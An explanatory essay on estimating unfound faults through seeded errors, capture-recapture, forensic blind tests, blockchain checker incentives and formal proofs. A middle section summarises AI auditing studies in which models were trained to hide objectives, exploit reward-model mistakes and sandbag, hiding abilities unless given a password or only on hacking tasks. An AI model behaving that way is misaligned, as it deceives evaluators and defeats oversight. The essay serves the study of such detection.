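### Estimating what remains from planted faults

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested in the early 1970s that programmers could estimate the number of errors in a program by adding some of their own. Suppose a developer plants 20 seeded faults in a system and gives it to testers who don't know where they are. The testers find 15 of the 20, along with 30 real faults. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 30 are 75% of the real faults:

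Real faults ≈ real faults found ÷ share of seeded faults found = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

About 10 real faults therefore remain. This estimate is rough because testers with a true detection rate anywhere from 51% to 91% could plausibly have found 15 of 20. The system could have had 33 to 59 real faults, which would leave 3 to 29 undetected.

Planting more faults would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct the error if seeded faults are easier to find than real ones. The table shows how many real faults would remain if the testers found the same 30 but were worse at finding real faults than seeded ones.

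| Share of real faults the testers find | Real faults in total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, the same as for seeded faults | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 |

The testers' results would not show which row was correct. The lower rows are quite plausible, because the people who plant faults and the testers who look for them are both limited to the sorts of faults they can think of.

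One remedy is to test challengers on faults that arose naturally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules. The tests included historical bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Historical bugs may be too easy, because somebody has already found them. But they are a better test than planted crashes, since logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, and a tool could catch every planted crash while missing almost every logic bug.

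Seeded faults also help when testers find no real faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system contains one serious fault. If testers find 15 of 20 seeded faults but no real ones, that chance falls to 20%. If they find all 20 seeded faults but no real ones, they could still plausibly miss up to 14% of such faults, so a cautious reader should put the chance of a serious fault at about 12%.

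### Comparing two independent teams

Two teams can estimate the number of remaining faults without planting any. Suppose the first finds 30 faults and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, its 20 imply a total of 50:

Total faults ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The teams found 38 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

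The estimate assumes that a fault the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. Teams with similar training will often find the same easy faults, which makes the estimate too low. If the overlap had been 18 instead of 12, the formula would have given a total of 33 faults, of which the teams would have found 32, and their work would have seemed almost finished. Teams that divide the system between them will have a small overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

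The estimate leaves out faults that neither team can see. If the system had another 25 such faults, the teams would report the same numbers and still estimate that 12 remained, when the true figure was 37. Similar teams may share blind spots, so it is safer to treat their estimate as a minimum.

### Blind tests in Houston's crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed invented cases with real ones since 2015. Staff from a separate quality division prepare evidence for which they know the correct result and submit it under false names. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre submitted 973 such cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

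Disguising the tests seems to matter. In a 1977 study, laboratories seemed to produce both false positives and false negatives more often on disguised samples than on open tests.

It is hard to disguise tests as real cases. Analysts at Houston's forensic centre spotted tests because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer or the fingerprints were too good. One examiner suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar". She had never examined that gun, but it was a test. The centre gave a Starbucks gift card to anyone who identified a test and charged $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts' explanations of how they spotted tests helped the centre improve later ones, but the reward also made analysts more alert to them.

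The 901 results are weaker evidence for some methods than for others. In 40 of the cases, examiners knew they were in a special check. Without those and the 51 that analysts recognised, 810 cases remain, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 270 for the rate of unsatisfactory results. But most of these cases involved drugs or blood alcohol. Only 106 were unrecognised fingerprint comparisons, for which the limit is about 1 in 35, far too high to rule out an error rate of one in several hundred.

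An answer can also be graded satisfactory without being correct. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 blind cases in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, including 106 of the 143 in which the items came from different guns. The centre accepts that answer if the marks are too poor for a firm conclusion, and it made many of the tests hard on purpose. Its policy is reasonable, but an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would also make no false matches, so a reader needs to know how often examiners gave that answer as well as how often they were wrong.

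The programme also produced some evidence about how well examiners check one another. The second examiner in a firearms case normally sees the first one's conclusions. The centre hid them in the 40 special checks, and the two examiners disagreed in eight of these and had to discuss the case. Neuman and colleagues record only one such disagreement in the blind test cases from 2018 to 2021. The two sets of cases are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits what happened in the Mayfield case, where the verifiers knew the first examiner's answer.

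The tests revealed some faults that ordinary casework might never have exposed. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, and the centre then added a third check. The people who set the tests made mistakes too. The quality division contaminated a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it.

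Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies cost little except in toxicology, where they came to $28,901 in 2018. By then the centre was aiming to run tests equal to 5% of each section's casework.

### Auditors searching for a planted flaw

AI researchers have run similar tests on people who audit models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The model tried to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, including things that system rewarded by mistake, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

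The fourth team's failure is a reason to be careful when outside testers find no faults, since many of them have no more access than that team had. The three successes may also be too encouraging, because the training data included documents describing the scoring system's mistakes. A flaw that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. Some of the models also had harmless but suspicious habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

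In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and examine internal signals, but could not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that only Cedar was fit for use. Cedar was a sandbagger that imitated a weaker model's answers unless it was given a password.

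In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. After training on a single correct answer, Cedar improved so much that the auditors realised it had been sandbagging. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises, and they ran out of time to train it on one of those exercises. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than they could have expected from tossing a coin.

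The exercise may have been harder than a real audit, because the first team had trained models to deceive the second. It also involved only one team of auditors, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. Still, the auditors had more access than many outside testers get, and they cleared the wrong model. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Training on one correct answer to a task brought out both sandbaggers' full ability on that task. It sometimes improved honest models too, which makes them harder to tell from sandbaggers but isn't a problem when measuring what a model can do.

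Researchers need many more models to estimate detection rates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if at least one of the auditor's ten guesses was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Another tool lowered its success rate to 22.3%.

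The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only about 31% on models that had learned it from examples. If a model had a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never raised false alarms, finding nothing would lower that chance to 13% at the first success rate but only to 41% at the second. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is more like a naturally occurring flaw.

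The study also can't show how often the auditor raises false alarms, because all 56 models were hiding something. In the sandbagging exercise, false alarms about honest models were a large part of why the auditors failed.

### Why checkers stop checking

Auditors in these exercises had good reason to expect a planted flaw, so they had much more reason to look carefully than people who check a system that is nearly always right.

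Designers of blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, have studied this problem closely. Repeating every calculation on every computer would take a lot of computing power, so in a design called an optimistic rollup, one party does the calculations off the blockchain and posts the result. The result stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period. Checkers must put down a deposit before they can dispute a result, and they lose the deposit if they are wrong.

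*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models what happens if checkers earn money only by finding errors. Suppose it costs $1 to check a result, and the first person to find an error earns $1,000. Checking is profitable only if more than one result in 1,000 is wrong. If checkers deter all cheating, they earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Raising the reward to $1 million would make checking profitable at lower error rates, but checkers would still lose money if fewer than one result in a million was wrong.

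This "verifier's dilemma" may make a clean record weaker evidence over time. The longer nobody finds an error, the less checkers expect to earn, so the chance of detecting one may fall just as users become more confident. Truebit, a blockchain company, says the idea comes from a 2015 paper that its founder, Jason Teutsch, wrote with three colleagues. In July of that year, part of the Bitcoin network extended an invalid version of the ledger because some participants had skipped the checks.

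Some people will check because their own money is at risk. But *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) points out that even with rewards for finding errors and penalties for missing them, constant checking may not be worth its cost.

### Paying people to find planted errors

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes that Truebit plant errors in about one task in 1,000 and pay a jackpot to whoever catches them, so that there is always something to find. The paper first considers paying people for each check, but a checker could take the money without looking. It then considers paying only for errors, but nobody would look if they expected none.

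The planted errors work as follows:

1. The party doing the task prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and commits to both in a coded form that hides them.
2. A random draw decides which answer to submit. Only the party doing the task knows the outcome.
3. Checkers decide whether to dispute the answer.
4. If somebody disputes a planted error, the system reveals that it was planted, pays the jackpot and releases the correct answer.

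If a check costs $1 and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, a jackpot of $1,000 covers the cost of checking even if nobody ever makes a real mistake. The system could also measure the checkers' chance of detecting an error by recording how many of the planted errors they caught.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that users of the scheme would have to pay an extra 5 to 50 times the cost of the task, mostly to keep enough checkers interested. They also called the lure of the jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel", because people would look for ways to win without checking anything.

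One way to cheat is to enter under several names. Truebit therefore halves each winner's payment for every additional winner, so two winners of a $1,000 jackpot get $500 each and three get $250 each. In a single round, a person who enters under two names earns no more than they would under one.

Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, showed that this protection can fail when the game is repeated. In their example, a newcomer joining one existing checker can expect to earn about 1.13 times the cost of checking, which makes joining just worthwhile. If the existing checker always enters under two names, the newcomer can expect only 0.56 times the cost and stays away. The system then appears to have two checkers but depends on one, who might be dishonest. They proved that this can happen under every payment rule of this type, though not that it must. They were promoting a rival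 design, in which the people who set up a program name the checkers they trust.

Others have tried to make checkers prove that they are working. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing planted errors with evidence that each participant did the calculation independently. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests for the checkers of optimistic rollups, with a fine for anyone who fails to respond correctly and on time. Both methods reward the work of checking, but they don't measure how many errors the checkers would catch.

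People who review an AI system's work can face the same problem as blockchain checkers. If 999 answers in 1,000 are right, a tired reviewer can approve them all and rarely be caught. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and shows which of them miss the weapons. A company could plant known errors among AI answers for the same reasons, provided it removed the errors before anyone relied on the answers.

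Like Truebit's scheme, a bug bounty pays people to find faults, but it doesn't guarantee that there are any. Participants may give up once they think the easy faults have been found, so later hours may be weaker evidence of reliability than earlier ones. Planting a few faults and paying people who find them would give participants a reason to continue. It would also make a report such as "1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" much easier to interpret, because the company could say how many of the planted faults the same people had found.

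Bounties also have to compete with what an attacker could steal. In January 2026 an attacker made an estimated $26 million from a pricing error in a Truebit contract, as the security firm Halborn explains. The error was in the sale of Truebit's tokens, not in its system for checking calculations. The contract had survived for five years, but its source code was secret, so that survival was weak evidence that it was sound.

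### Audits and proofs

A random audit, like the one of Medicare Advantage denials, doesn't depend on anyone choosing to complain, but the auditors still have to recognise wrong decisions. If they catch only 80% of wrong decisions and report an error rate of 20%, the true rate is 25%. Seeding the sample with decisions known to be wrong can also measure the share that auditors catch.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones no tester would think of. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Until recently, such proofs took experts years of work. A program called a proof checker can verify each logical step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

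Claude tried to formally verify libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzing tests on open-source software. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, calls formal verification the gold standard for software correctness. Claude turned existing tests into precise claims and tried to prove them for all inputs under 64 megabytes, far more than any test could try. It found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Passing years of automated tests had therefore been poor evidence that these libraries were free of bugs.

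The proofs cover only the property that Anthropic specified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks when a program starts from one of 239 points. The proofs also assume that the processor and operating system behave as modelled. A library could meet these conditions and still give the wrong answer. Horizon recorded the delivery to the Dalmellington branch four times without crashing, so a proof that it never crashed would not have exposed the error.

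Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this service, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. This is harder for a language model's answers, because nobody has a precise definition of "harmful advice" to use in a proof.

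People therefore still have to check that the property is the right one, although it is usually much shorter than the program. To help with this, a developer can plant a fault in the program and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the property doesn't cover that fault.
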